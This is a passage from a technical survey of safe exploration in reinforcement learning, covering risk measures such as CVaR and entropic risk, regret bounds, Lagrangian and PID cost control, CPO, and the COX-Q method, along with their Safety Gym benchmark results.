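(2/3) × ln(1/(2.4δ)) × Σ (1 + r⋆² + rᵢ²)/gᵢ²

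The sum covers every drug except the best. The 1 also appears in the bound for ordinary comparisons, while the two squared ratios account for the extra trials needed to find each drug's limit. In one comparison from the paper's experiments, r⋆ is 1, rᵢ is 0.6 and the difference is 0.4. For an error probability of 5%, the bound is 21 trials, or 9 without the squared ratios.

This bound applies even if someone gives the scientist a list of permitted doses that are all safe, without saying so. The extra trials are therefore due to having to locate the toxicity limit, which the ranking of the drugs depends on, and not to cautious dosing. SWEET avoids these extra trials because its learner already knows the costs.

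If effect and toxicity merely rise with the dose, safe trials alone may not be enough to prove that one drug is worse than another. The scientist needs an upper bound on the worse drug's effect at the limit, and only a dose at or above the limit can provide one. Wang and colleagues therefore allow doses slightly over the limit in this version. The smaller the permitted excess, the more trials the method needs. In simulated tests with 3 to 20 drugs, the method used about half as many trials as SafeOpt, which spent trials on finding the highest safe doses of inferior drugs.

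A limit can also make each trial less informative. Shang, Barlier and colleagues (2023), in *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification*, simulated a choice among four options, two of them almost identical. Testing a third option was the quickest way to tell those two apart, but it was safe only up to half strength. Half the strength gives half the signal, so with the same noise, the same precision takes four times as many trials. An ordinary method stopped after 1,915 trials on average, and 93.5% of its choices were unsafe. The safe version made no unsafe choices but took 4,254 trials. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) describes another reason for extra measurements. A learner can rule out an option by showing that it is unsafe or that it is inferior, but it does not know beforehand which is easier, so it has to measure both.

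All these methods run until they reach the required confidence in the answer, but an engineer with a fixed budget has to stop when the trials run out. In *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation*, Zhang, Fiez and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have studied the fixed-budget case less, and propose reserving some trials for a final check. The exploration phase gradually eliminates candidates and keeps the one most likely to beat the current version on every measure, such as revenue and safety. A separate randomised comparison then tests it against the current version.

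### Collecting data with a frozen policy

SWEET updates its policy after every episode. This is hard to do safely when the policy is a large neural network, because each update can change its behaviour unpredictably. A more cautious approach is to freeze the policy before it leaves the simulator, let it collect data in a single round of deployment, and retrain it afterwards. Engineers can test the exact policy that will run before they deploy it.

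The difficulty is that policies trained on a fixed dataset usually avoid anything the data do not cover, so they collect little that is new. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, train a policy to travel along the edge of the region that its data or simulator covers well. They assume a map U(s) of how unreliable the simulator is in each state s, and they choose a target level of moderate uncertainty. For a move Δs from state s, the policy receives this bonus on top of its normal reward:

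α(s) × (∇U(s) · Δs) + β(s) × (W∇U(s) · Δs)

Here ∇U(s) is the direction in which uncertainty rises fastest. The weight α is positive below the target level and negative above it, so the first term rewards movement towards the edge from either side. In two dimensions, the matrix W rotates this direction by 90 degrees, so the second term rewards movement along the edge. The second term's weight β is 1 at the target level and shrinks with distance from it. If the uncertainty is 1 below the target, α is 0.76 and β is 0.24.

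The second term prevents what Roknilamouki and colleagues call parking, in which a policy that earns a bonus just for being at the edge can go to one spot and stay there. An ordinary exploration bonus would fade with repeated visits, but a frozen policy can't update its bonus. The first term alone does not prevent parking, because it sums to approximately zero over a trip around the edge in small steps.

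They tested the method in a simulated two-dimensional navigation task, in which a point had 60 steps to reach a goal and the simulator was unreliable in part of the area. Averaged over five training runs, the share of time spent near the edge rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.75. Unsafe moves fell to zero in all five runs, and the policy reached the goal in nearly 100% of episodes. It typically circled the uncertain area first and headed for the goal near the end. A policy trained with a bonus for being at the edge visited only a small part of it.

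The experiment supports the bonus design but hardly tests its safety in practice. Roknilamouki and colleagues wrote the uncertainty map by hand, but a real project would have to estimate it, and a frozen policy cannot correct mistakes in the map during deployment. They also did not retrain a policy on the collected data, so the experiment does not show how much the data would improve it. In more than two dimensions, the edge has many directions along it, and a single choice of W may keep the policy circling on one narrow track. The researchers suggest training one policy that can follow many choices of W and switching between them during deployment.

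## Limiting the worst outcomes instead of the average

OptPess-LP and SWEET limit expected cost, which can hide rare disasters. Suppose a delivery robot earns 20 per episode, minus the cost of any damage it does. Two policies cause these costs over ten episodes:

- **Steady:** 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3
- **Erratic:** 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 4, 15

The average cost is 2 in both cases, so both policies meet a limit of 2 on expected cost, although the erratic one did 15 units of damage in a single episode. CVaR tells them apart because it averages only the worst outcomes. For a total reward R and a share τ of the worst cases, it is:

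CVaR = the largest value, over all targets b, of b − (1/τ) × E[max(b − R, 0)]

The term max(b − R, 0) is the shortfall, the amount by which an episode's reward R falls below the target b. The erratic policy earns 20 in seven episodes and 19, 16 and 5 in the other three. With τ at 20% and a target of 16, only the last episode falls short, by 11, so the average shortfall is 1.1 and the formula gives 16 − 1.1/0.2 = 10.5. No other target gives a higher value, so the erratic policy's CVaR is 10.5, which is also the average of its two worst rewards. The steady policy's CVaR is 17.

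Most research on learning with CVaR uses it as the learner's goal instead of a separate limit. Harm counts as lost reward, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest CVaR.

### What a tail measure costs in episodes

At the 5% level, only about 50 of 1,000 episodes show how bad the tail is. The other 950 only help to locate the boundary of the worst 5%. If outcomes vary as much among the 50 as among all 1,000, the average over the 50 has an error about 4.5 times as large as the average over all 1,000.

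Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, proved that no learner can avoid this difficulty. With S states, A actions, K episodes and total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the regret on the hardest problems is at least of the order of √(SAK/τ). Their proof uses two options, one that fails in 5% of trials and one that fails in 4%. Each gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so their average rewards differ by only 0.01. At the 5% level, the first option has a CVaR of 0 because its worst 5% of trials are all failures. The second has a CVaR of 0.2 because a fifth of its worst 5% are successes. Telling the two failure rates apart takes on the order of 500 trials.

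Their learning method, CVaR-UCBVI, repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from past episodes.
2. For each target b, find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall, after subtracting a bonus for states and actions with few visits.
3. Choose the target with the highest estimated CVaR and run its policy for one episode.

During the episode, the learner tracks how much of the target remains. It needs this number as well as the state because once the total reward has passed the target, later steps can't cause a shortfall.

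Wang and colleagues proved that the regret of this method grows at most like √(SAK)/τ. If the total reward varies smoothly and has no gaps in its range, they showed that the regret grows at most like √(SAK/τ), which matches the lower bound. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) removed the smoothness condition without changing the method. A target of zero always gives a CVaR estimate of zero, so the target that the learner chooses must give an estimate of at least zero. This is possible only if the estimated average shortfall is at most τ. Because the shortfall is between 0 and 1, its variance is no larger than its average, so it varies little when τ is small, apart from estimation errors.

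The table shows how many episodes it takes to bring the average regret down to 0.1 with 10 states and 4 actions, ignoring constants, logarithms and smaller terms.

| Share of worst cases | If regret grows like √(SAK/τ) | If regret grows like √(SAK)/τ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary average) | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 5% | 80,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1% | 400,000 | 40 million |

The sharper bound agrees with the simple count that if one episode in 20 is informative, the learner needs 20 times as many episodes. But the smaller terms in Chen's bound still grow like 1/τ. For episodes of 10 steps, including these terms raises the figure for 5% from 80,000 to more than 5 million.

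Low CVaR regret, which Wang and colleagues describe as a guarantee of safe exploration, guarantees safety only in a weak sense. The method uses optimistic estimates of shortfalls it has not measured, so it can run a disastrous policy early on. The bound limits the total loss over all episodes but doesn't protect any single episode.

### Exponential weight on bad outcomes

Another common measure of risk has no cut-off between the tail and the rest. It gives every outcome a weight that rises exponentially as the reward falls:

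V = (1/β) × ln E[exp(βR)]

A negative β makes the learner risk-averse. When β is close to zero, V is roughly the average reward plus β/2 times the variance. For the delivery robot, the measures compare as follows.

| Measure of total reward | Steady | Erratic |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 18 | 18 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 17 | 10.5 |
| Exponential, β = −0.1 | 18.0 | 16.6 |
| Exponential, β = −0.5 | 17.9 | 9.6 |

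Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the regret of any learner under this measure can grow exponentially with both risk aversion and episode length. When each of H steps pays between 0 and 1, the lower bound over T steps in total is of the order of:

((exp(|β|H/2) − 1)/|β|) × √(T ln T)

With β at −0.5, the factor in front of the square root is about 22 for episodes of 10 steps, 295 for 20 steps and 44,000 for 40 steps. For a risk-neutral learner, it would be 5, 10 and 20.

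Very rare failures cause this growth. Suppose a policy earns 20 in almost every 20-step episode but earns nothing in one episode out of 22,000. The failure lowers the average reward by about 0.001, but with β at −0.5 it lowers V from 20 to 18.6. A learner has to run tens of thousands of episodes to see such a failure once.

The first learning methods for this measure had a worse upper bound, with an extra factor of exp(|β|H²), which is about 5 × 10²¹ for β = −0.5 and 10 steps. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021) removed that factor in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. They made the exploration bonus shrink towards the end of each episode, when less reward remains to be collected. The improved bound is still exponential in |β|H.

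Learning with a simulator also takes exponentially many samples. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a version of the problem that applies the entropic risk measure at every step and lets the learner query any state and action. Its bounds on the number of samples grow with the effective length of an episode at the same exponential rate as the known lower bound.

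The contrast with CVaR comes partly from how rewards are scaled. The exponent is |β| times the maximum total reward in an episode, and the CVaR bounds set that maximum to 1. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) therefore states its lower bound in terms of the highest achievable reward instead of the number of steps.

An extremely cautious learner can need fewer samples than a moderately cautious one. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) applies CVaR at each step instead of to the whole episode. If τ, the share of worst outcomes that CVaR averages over, is no larger than the smallest transition probability p, only the worst possible next state counts. The learner then has to find out which next states are possible, but not how likely each one is. This takes about SA/p simulator samples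 for S states and A actions, whatever the desired precision. With 10 states, 4 actions and p = 0.01, it takes about 4,000 samples.

### A learner that ignores its successes

The regret bounds apply to small problems where the learner can count visits to every state. For neural networks, the usual approach is a *policy gradient*, which runs a batch of episodes and then adjusts the policy to make the actions of better episodes more likely. The standard version for CVaR keeps only the worst episodes of each batch. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can stop the learning altogether.

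The main test is a simulated maze with a short and a long route to a target worth 16 points. Each step deducts one point, up to a total of 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short route charges a random toll that averages 32 points. The expected toll is 6.4 points, so the short route still has the best average reward, but the long route has the best CVaR at the 5% level.

In each training step, the learner runs N = 400 episodes and keeps the worst 20. It then changes the policy in this direction:

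(1/20) × sum over the worst 20 episodes of (Rᵢ − q) × (the change that makes the actions of episode i more likely)

Here q is the highest reward among those 20 episodes. Since Rᵢ − q is negative or zero, the update makes the actions of the worst episodes less likely. The learner began to avoid the guard, and by about the 15th step, up to half of the episodes in a batch reached the target by the long route. But none of these was among the worst 20, so they did not affect the update. The worst 20 now reached neither the guard nor the target, and all had the same reward, −32, so every Rᵢ − q was zero and so was the update. The learner settled on a policy that avoids the guard and never reaches the target.

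Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success*. They proved that if a share w of episodes ties for the lowest reward, and w is larger than the CVaR share α, the probability of escaping within n training steps is at most:

n × exp(−2N(w − α)²)

If 25% of episodes are tied, the CVaR share is 5% and each batch has 400 episodes, the chance of an escape is below one in ten million even over a million steps. In the maze, 90% of episodes were tied. Larger batches make an escape less likely because their worst 5% almost never includes an episode from outside the tie.

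Their method, CeSoR, combines two remedies. The first tightens the risk level gradually. The learner starts by using all episodes, then shrinks the share it uses until it reaches the target level after 80% of training. In the maze, which had 250 training steps, it used about half of each batch at step 100 and only the worst 5% from step 200 onwards. It could therefore learn from the successful episodes early in training.

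The second remedy is to sample harder conditions more often. A separate program controls how often the guard appears and how large the toll is. After each batch, it checks which conditions led to the worst rewards and makes them more common in the next batch. One-fifth of the episodes keep the original conditions, in case the dangerous conditions change as the policy does. To correct for this sampling, the learner weights each episode by the original probability of its conditions divided by the new probability. If the program raises the chance of a guard from 20% to 60%, an episode with a guard gets a weight of 1/3 and one without a guard gets a weight of 2. A program that sampled exactly from the worst 5% would in theory make up for the loss of the other 95%, but the actual gain is smaller.

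Neither remedy was enough alone. With only gradual tightening, the learner came to prefer the short route and had stopped trying the long one by the time the risk level was strict. With only harder sampling, it still did not learn from its successes. The table gives the results in the maze. A distributional method learns the whole range of possible rewards for each action.

| Method | Average reward | CVaR, worst 5% |
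|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient for the average | 4 | −63 |
| Distributional method for the average | 3 | −73 |
| Standard policy gradient for CVaR | −32 | −32 |
| Distributional method for CVaR | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

The other two tests used the worst 1% of episodes, so the standard method had only four episodes per batch to learn from. In a driving game, a car had to follow an erratic leader closely for 30 seconds. The leader braked hard in about 4% of episodes. CeSoR cut the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the other methods and avoided the rare collisions that the policy trained for the average had. The standard CVaR method did worse than the policy trained for the average, even on CVaR.

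In the third test, the learner rented servers for a website whose traffic surged in about one of every 72 episodes. Compared with the policy trained for the average, CeSoR had a 44% lower CVaR cost and a 7% higher average cost. Compared with the standard CVaR method, its CVaR cost was 17% lower and its average cost was 33% lower. CeSoR usually ran five servers and added more during a surge, while the standard CVaR method always rented eight.

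CeSoR's final policy achieved strong results, but training it on real equipment would be dangerous. The learner starts with no aversion to risk, and the sampling program then exposes it to more danger than it would normally meet. The maze alone took 100,000 training episodes. The method therefore suits a simulator whose conditions the engineer can control.

*Return Capping* (2025) discards no episodes but limits how much a good one can count. This can work because, in the CVaR formula, reducing the average shortfall below a fixed target b is the same as raising the average of the rewards capped at b. If the erratic robot's rewards are capped at 16, their average is 14.9, the average shortfall is 1.1 and the CVaR is again 10.5. In the maze, a long-route episode would count as better than −32 under any cap above −32, so the learner could learn from it. However, the right cap depends on the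 best policy, which the learner doesn't know yet.

Another approach mixes a policy trained for average return with an adjustable one. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) points out that this works mainly where cautious and ordinary policies would choose the same action in most states, unlike in the maze, where they take different routes.

### Chance and ignorance

The guard's toll varies by chance, and more training doesn't make it more predictable. Researchers call this *aleatoric* uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from limited data, so it shrinks as the learner collects more. If an action's reward has a standard deviation of 10, the learner's estimate of the average is accurate to within about 1 after 100 trials and 0.1 after 10,000, but the next reward is as unpredictable as before.

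A learner can explore badly if it confuses its own ignorance with chance variation in the rewards. If it penalises both, an untried action that always gives a reward of 8 looks risky, so the learner stays with a familiar action that gives 5, although one trial would have shown that the other is better. If it bases its exploration bonus on how much the rewards vary, the bonus never fades, and the learner keeps returning to the noisiest action without learning anything new.

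CVaR-UCBVI and the methods of Fei and colleagues treat chance and lack of knowledge separately. The share τ or the parameter β sets the aversion to chance, while a separate bonus, which shrinks with visits, makes the learner's estimates optimistic where it has little data. For a risk-averse learner, Fei and colleagues subtract the bonus from the average of exp(βR), because a lower average there means a higher value. The two kinds of uncertainty still affect each other. Under the exponential measure, a learner that is more averse to chance needs far more data to resolve its uncertainty about the environment.

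### When a loss has no limit

Optimism about the unknown makes sense only if the loss from a bad trial is bounded. The CVaR bounds assume this by scaling every total reward to between 0 and 1. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) drops this assumption and instead lets the learner abstain.

In each of T rounds, the learner sees an input x, a list of n numbers that describes the situation. It can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit, which means running an existing policy. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit. If the learner abstains, it doesn't find out what reward committing would have given, and it has no supervisor to ask.

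The learner relies on three assumptions. Committing has a positive expected reward at one familiar input, which serves as the origin. The expected reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. The inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the learner's actions don't affect which inputs come later.

Liaw and Plaut first show that some caution is necessary. If the average distance of inputs from the origin is infinite, a learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But caution can't always prevent large regret. Suppose every input lies at distance T, and the reward for committing is either always 1 or always 1 − LT. A learner that commits once may lose about LT, and one that never commits may forgo a total of T, so regret grows in proportion to T either way.

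Their rule for when to try has three parts:

1. If the input is farther than ln T from the origin, abstain.
2. Otherwise, find the small cube of inputs that contains it. The cubes have sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)), and the learner keeps the average reward of past attempts in each.
3. Commit, unless the average plus a margin for noise plus L√n × w is below zero. In that case, abstain in this cube from then on.

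The rule is cautious about unfamiliar inputs and optimistic about familiar ones. Within the permitted distance, the expected loss from one attempt is at most about L × ln T, which is 9.2 for L = 1 and 10,000 rounds. With noise of size σ, the expected regret is at most of the order of:

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T)

The first part covers attempts at familiar inputs, and the second covers the reward lost by abstaining far from the origin. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average regret per round approaches zero as T grows.

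The approach can be extremely slow. A learner that always abstains loses at most 1 per round compared with the best choice. If L + σ² is 1 and distant inputs are negligible, the bound improves on that only after about 25 million rounds when the input is a single number, and about 10²⁰ when it is two numbers, ignoring constants. With two numbers and 10,000 rounds, there are about 27,000 cubes, so the learner can't try them all. Liaw and Plaut suggest that sharing information between neighbouring cubes could speed up learning.

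The learner also has to know L. If its value for L is too low, it may give up on a cube that still contains inputs worth committing to, and a single attempt can lose more than the engineer expects. The loss it may risk in one attempt also grows with the planned number of rounds. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no single error in their model is irreparable, since a long enough run can make up for it. The model therefore leaves out accidents that end the run or trap the learner.

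## Neural-network agents in the Safety Gym tests

Guarantees like OptPess-LP's don't cover robots with neural-network policies, so researchers rely mainly on experiments to compare methods for training these robots safely. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for such comparisons, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Safety Gym has three robots. Point turns and drives on a flat surface, Car steers by driving its two wheels separately, and Doggo walks on four legs with 12 joints. The task is to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals. The robot should avoid danger zones marked on the ground, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and wrong buttons. The three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter make 18 tests. The layout changes in every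 episode, so a policy can't succeed by memorising a route.

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost. Ray and colleagues set the limit on expected cost at 25 per episode. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and Doggo for 100 million steps.

The Safety Gym tests scored each method on the final policy's reward, on how far that policy's cost exceeded the limit, and on the *cost rate*, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. A learner that averages a cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode has a cost rate of 0.025. The cost rate measures the harm done during learning, but, like a signed sum of violations, it lets low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones.

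The table gives averages over the 18 tests, as multiples of PPO's result. PPO and TRPO are standard policy gradient methods that restrict how much each update can change the policy, and both ignore cost. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is a version of TRPO that checks the cost limit at every update.

| Method | Final reward | Final excess over the limit | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
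| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The methods that ignored cost earned the most reward and exceeded the cost limit. Adding Lagrange multipliers removed almost all of the excess cost, but also at least two-thirds of the reward. With Doggo, the two multiplier methods earned 0% and 5% of PPO's reward, so they kept to the limit without learning the task. CPO earned more than the multiplier methods but stayed well above the limit. These early results come from three runs per test, with settings that Ray and colleagues tuned by hand.

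### One update of the multiplier

With a neural network, the multiplier method repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, 30 at a time for Point and Car.
2. Calculate the average cost per episode, C.
3. Update the price on cost: λ ← λ + α(C − d), with λ never below zero.
4. Adjust the network to raise reward minus λ times cost.
5. Discard the batch and collect a new one with the updated policy.

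Suppose the cost limit d is 25, the multiplier λ is 0.5, the step size α is 0.01 and the batch has an average cost of 65. The multiplier rises to 0.5 + 0.01 × (65 − 25) = 0.9. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) divide the whole objective by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't make the policy update too large. With this division, the weight on cost rises from 0.5/1.5, or 33%, to 0.9/1.9, or 47%.

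A single update changes the policy only slightly, so the next batch will probably exceed the limit too, and the price will rise again.

### Why cost swings around the limit

As in the turbine example, the penalty weight usually starts at zero and rises only after the learner has exceeded the limit. The proofs that the method eventually finds a good policy also require the weight to change more slowly than the policy, so the learner can update its policy many times while still exceeding the limit.

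A high starting penalty weight helps only for a while. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) started one weight at 1,000, which kept a simple robot within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward. They note that the weight can fall again before the robot learns a new and more dangerous skill. Their simulated four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its safety violations rose sharply.

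Later in training, cost tends to swing above and below the limit. The penalty per unit of cost keeps rising while cost is above the limit, so it peaks as cost comes back down to the limit. This high penalty pushes cost further down. The penalty then falls until cost has climbed back to the limit, by which time it is too low to stop cost from rising further.

Engineers know this pattern from machines that respond only to the running total of past errors, which they call integral control. Stooke and colleagues borrowed the standard remedy, *PID control*, which adds a proportional term for the current error and a derivative term for its rate of change:

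λ = K_P × (C − d) + K_I × I + K_D × (rise in C since the last update)

Here I is the running total of C − d, and neither I nor λ can fall below zero. A fall in cost counts as a rise of zero. Each K value sets the strength of one term, and setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary multiplier.

The table continues the example with K_I = 0.01 and compares the Lagrange multiplier with and without a proportional term with K_P = 0.02. Both cases use the same costs, although in real training a different multiplier would lead to different costs.

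| Average cost of the batch | Price, integral term only | Price with the proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 45 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

With the proportional term, the multiplier jumps as soon as cost is too high and comes down while cost is still falling, so it is less likely to push cost far below the limit. The derivative term can raise the multiplier before cost exceeds the limit. For example, with a limit of 25 and a K_D of 0.05, a rise in cost from 5 to 20 adds 0.75 to the multiplier.

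Stooke and colleagues tested the proportional term on four Safety Gym tasks. In all four, it reduced the total constraint violation during training across a wide range of values for the integral gain, K_I. A large K_I alone also removed the swings in cost, but the Lagrange multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. In a separate test, the derivative term prevented cost from overshooting the limit.

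Other researchers did not get the same benefit from PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between it and the ordinary multiplier after considerable tuning. On a task with the Car robot, the average training cost was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 with the ordinary multiplier. But the 1% of episodes with the highest costs had costs of at least 83 with PID control, compared with 64 without it.

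The paper's proposed method lets the policy observe how much of its cost allowance is left. Its average cost was 0.22 per episode, with slightly less reward. At least 99% of its episodes had no cost, so the rest must have averaged at least 22.

### What CPO guarantees

CPO does not wait for a price to adjust. At each update it looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward that meets two conditions:

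estimated cost of the new policy ≤ d

average KL divergence from the old policy ≤ δ

The KL divergence measures how much the action probabilities of two policies differ. The second condition defines a *trust region*, the set of policies close enough to the old one for its data to predict their results. The prediction still contains an error, because a new policy visits different states. Achiam and colleagues proved that the true cost of the new policy is at most:

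d + √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)²

Each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and ε is the largest change in expected later cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state.

If δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, for example, the formula allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140. But if the cost of each step is at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the guarantee rules out nothing. Reducing the permitted excess to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller, and the policy would hardly change from one update to the next. Achiam and colleagues derived a stricter update that guarantees the cost stays within the limit, but they chose the trust region because the stricter update's steps would be too small in practice.

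The working version of CPO departs further from the theory because it approximates reward and cost as linear near the current policy and estimates their slopes from a limited batch of episodes. If errors push the policy so far over the limit that no permitted update would bring it back, CPO ignores reward and updates the policy only to reduce cost.

In CPO's original tests, robots ran in circles within a safe area or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept cost close to the limit, while the multiplier method often overshot or overcorrected. The result was reversed in Safety Gym, and OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Safety Gym* (2019), called this surprising. Ray and colleagues inferred that the new tasks were harder and that CPO's approximation errors mattered more. They had also left out a part of the original CPO that predicted unsafe states and added a safety margin to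 the cost, so the comparison may understate what CPO can do.

*CSPO* (2026) describes C-TRPO, a successor from 2025 that builds the cost limit into the measure of distance between policies, so updates become more cautious near the limit.

### Fewer steps or less harm

PPO, TRPO and CPO are *on-policy* methods, which discard each batch of steps once the policy that collected it has changed. *Off-policy* methods keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, so they need far fewer new steps. This should also reduce harm, since Ray and colleagues note that a learner with no store of past experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them.

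Off-policy methods have often broken cost limits, partly because they underestimate cost. They rely on a *critic*, a network that predicts the total later reward or cost of an action, and the policy learns to prefer actions with low predicted cost. Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 5, and the predictions have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the ten predictions will be about 3.5 on average, so the learner underestimates the cost of the action it picks.

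*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies this error as a key cause of violations during training. Its method, MICE, stores unsafe states and adds an extra cost near them.

Exploration is the other source of harm. An off-policy learner can collect data with a different policy from the one it is training, such as one that chooses actions with uncertain but possibly high rewards. The final policy may stay within the limit even though the exploring policy exceeded it.

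### How COX-Q limits exploration

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) addresses both problems with a method called COX-Q. Before each step, COX-Q starts from the current policy's action and shifts it in a promising direction. It then sets a limit on the size of the shift.

If the critics predict a cost within the limit, the shift follows the direction in which the optimistic reward estimate rises fastest. If the predicted cost is above the limit, COX-Q starts from the reward direction minus λ times the cost direction. This combination can still point towards higher cost when the possible reward is large, so COX-Q removes the conflicting part. The shift then neither raises the estimated cost nor lowers the estimated reward.

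Suppose a car's action consists of acceleration and steering, and the policy varies both equally. Reward rises in the direction (4, 0), so only acceleration helps. Cost rises in the direction (2, −2), which means that accelerating is dangerous and steering to the positive side is safer. With λ = 0.5, the combined direction is:

(4, 0) − 0.5 × (2, −2) = (3, 1)

The effect on cost is 2 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 4, so this shift would make the situation more dangerous. Removing the part that lies along the cost direction gives:

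(3, 1) − (4/8) × (2, −2) = (2, 2)

The car now accelerates less and steers more. The estimated cost stays the same and the estimated reward still rises.

COX-Q caps the size of the shift by bounding the KL divergence between the exploring policy and the current one. The shift also may not push the predicted cost over the limit. If the predicted cost is 8, the limit is 10 and a full shift would raise the cost to 12, COX-Q makes half the shift. If the cost is already above the limit and the shift would raise it further, COX-Q makes no shift. COX-Q lowers the cap when the cost of recent steps has been above the limit and raises it when the cost has been below.

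All of this depends on the cost predictions. COX-Q uses five critics for cost and five for reward, and each predicts the possible totals as a list of quantiles, such as the values that 10%, 50% and 90% of outcomes stay below. In some tasks, COX-Q discards the lowest cost predictions and the highest reward predictions, because the learner otherwise tends to underestimate cost and overestimate reward. Disagreement between the critics indicates where the learner has too little data. For cost, COX-Q uses roughly the worst half of the quantiles, a form of CVaR.

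### Results in simulation

Li and colleagues first tested COX-Q on four walking robots with a speed limit, where each step above the speed limit added a cost of 1. COX-Q reached high rewards in fewer steps than the on-policy methods, and its final policies had almost no cost. Its training cost stayed near or below the cost limit, while each of the other off-policy methods had higher training costs on at least one task. The paper gives the cost limit as 5 in the main text and 25 in the appendix. The humanoid robot is a weak test of safety, because none of the rival methods trained it to walk fast enough to break the speed limit.

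The next five tasks came from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the main successor to Safety Gym. With a cost limit of 10 per episode, COX-Q earned at least as much reward as the other off-policy methods. It underestimated cost early in training and broke the limit, but its training and test costs both ended below it. The new exploration rule made little difference on these tasks because reward and cost directions conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps. Most of the benefit came from the quantile critics.

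The last test was driving in simulated traffic, with an overtaking task, an intersection and a T-junction. Each method trained for 512,000 steps per scenario, and its final policy drove 2,000 test episodes per scenario. The table shows totals across the three scenarios. SAC is a common off-policy method, CAL adds cautious cost estimates, and ORAC explores optimistically without a limit on training cost.

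| Method | Collisions in 6,000 test episodes | Test episodes that ran out of time | Unsafe events during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID control | 709 | 0 | 14,179 |
| SAC with a multiplier | 282 | 2 | 5,290 |
| CAL | 245 | 19 | 3,958 |
| ORAC with quantile critics | 143 | 985 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 132 | 5 | 4,582 |

COX-Q produced the best final policy, with the fewest collisions in the tests. ORAC had nearly as few, but only because it often failed to reach its destination. During training, however, CAL had fewer unsafe events than COX-Q. Li and colleagues trained each method only once per scenario, so small differences may be due to chance. They also switched off the automatic adjustment of the maximum shift in this test, because the cost was always above the limit and the adjustment would have ended exploration.

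None of the methods came close to meeting the cost limit of 0.01. Each unsafe event added 10 to the cost, so the limit allowed one event per 1,000 episodes. COX-Q had 23 per 1,000 in the tests. Li and colleagues had set an extremely strict limit to make conflicts between reward and cost common.

More recent work tries to reduce the swings in cost directly. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, November 2026) adds a step to off-policy training. When the critic predicts too high a cost for an action, the method tries small random changes to that action and trains the policy towards the version that best balances a lower cost against a small change. It doesn't alter the actions the robot carries out. On several Safety-Gymnasium tasks, this substantially reduced violations and swings, and rewards stayed similar or improved. SOOPER, from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), has also run on Safety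 Gym tasks, but it starts with a known safe policy.

The broadest recent comparison found no overall winner. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) moved this kind of test to graphics processors, which made training up to 200 times faster. They ran seven safe learning methods on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Each run lasted 500 million steps and used Safety Gym's cost limit of 25 per episode. They found that learning safe behaviour from camera images remains largely unsolved. All seven methods were on-policy, so the comparison doesn't show how COX-Q would rank.

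### What a simulated cost measures

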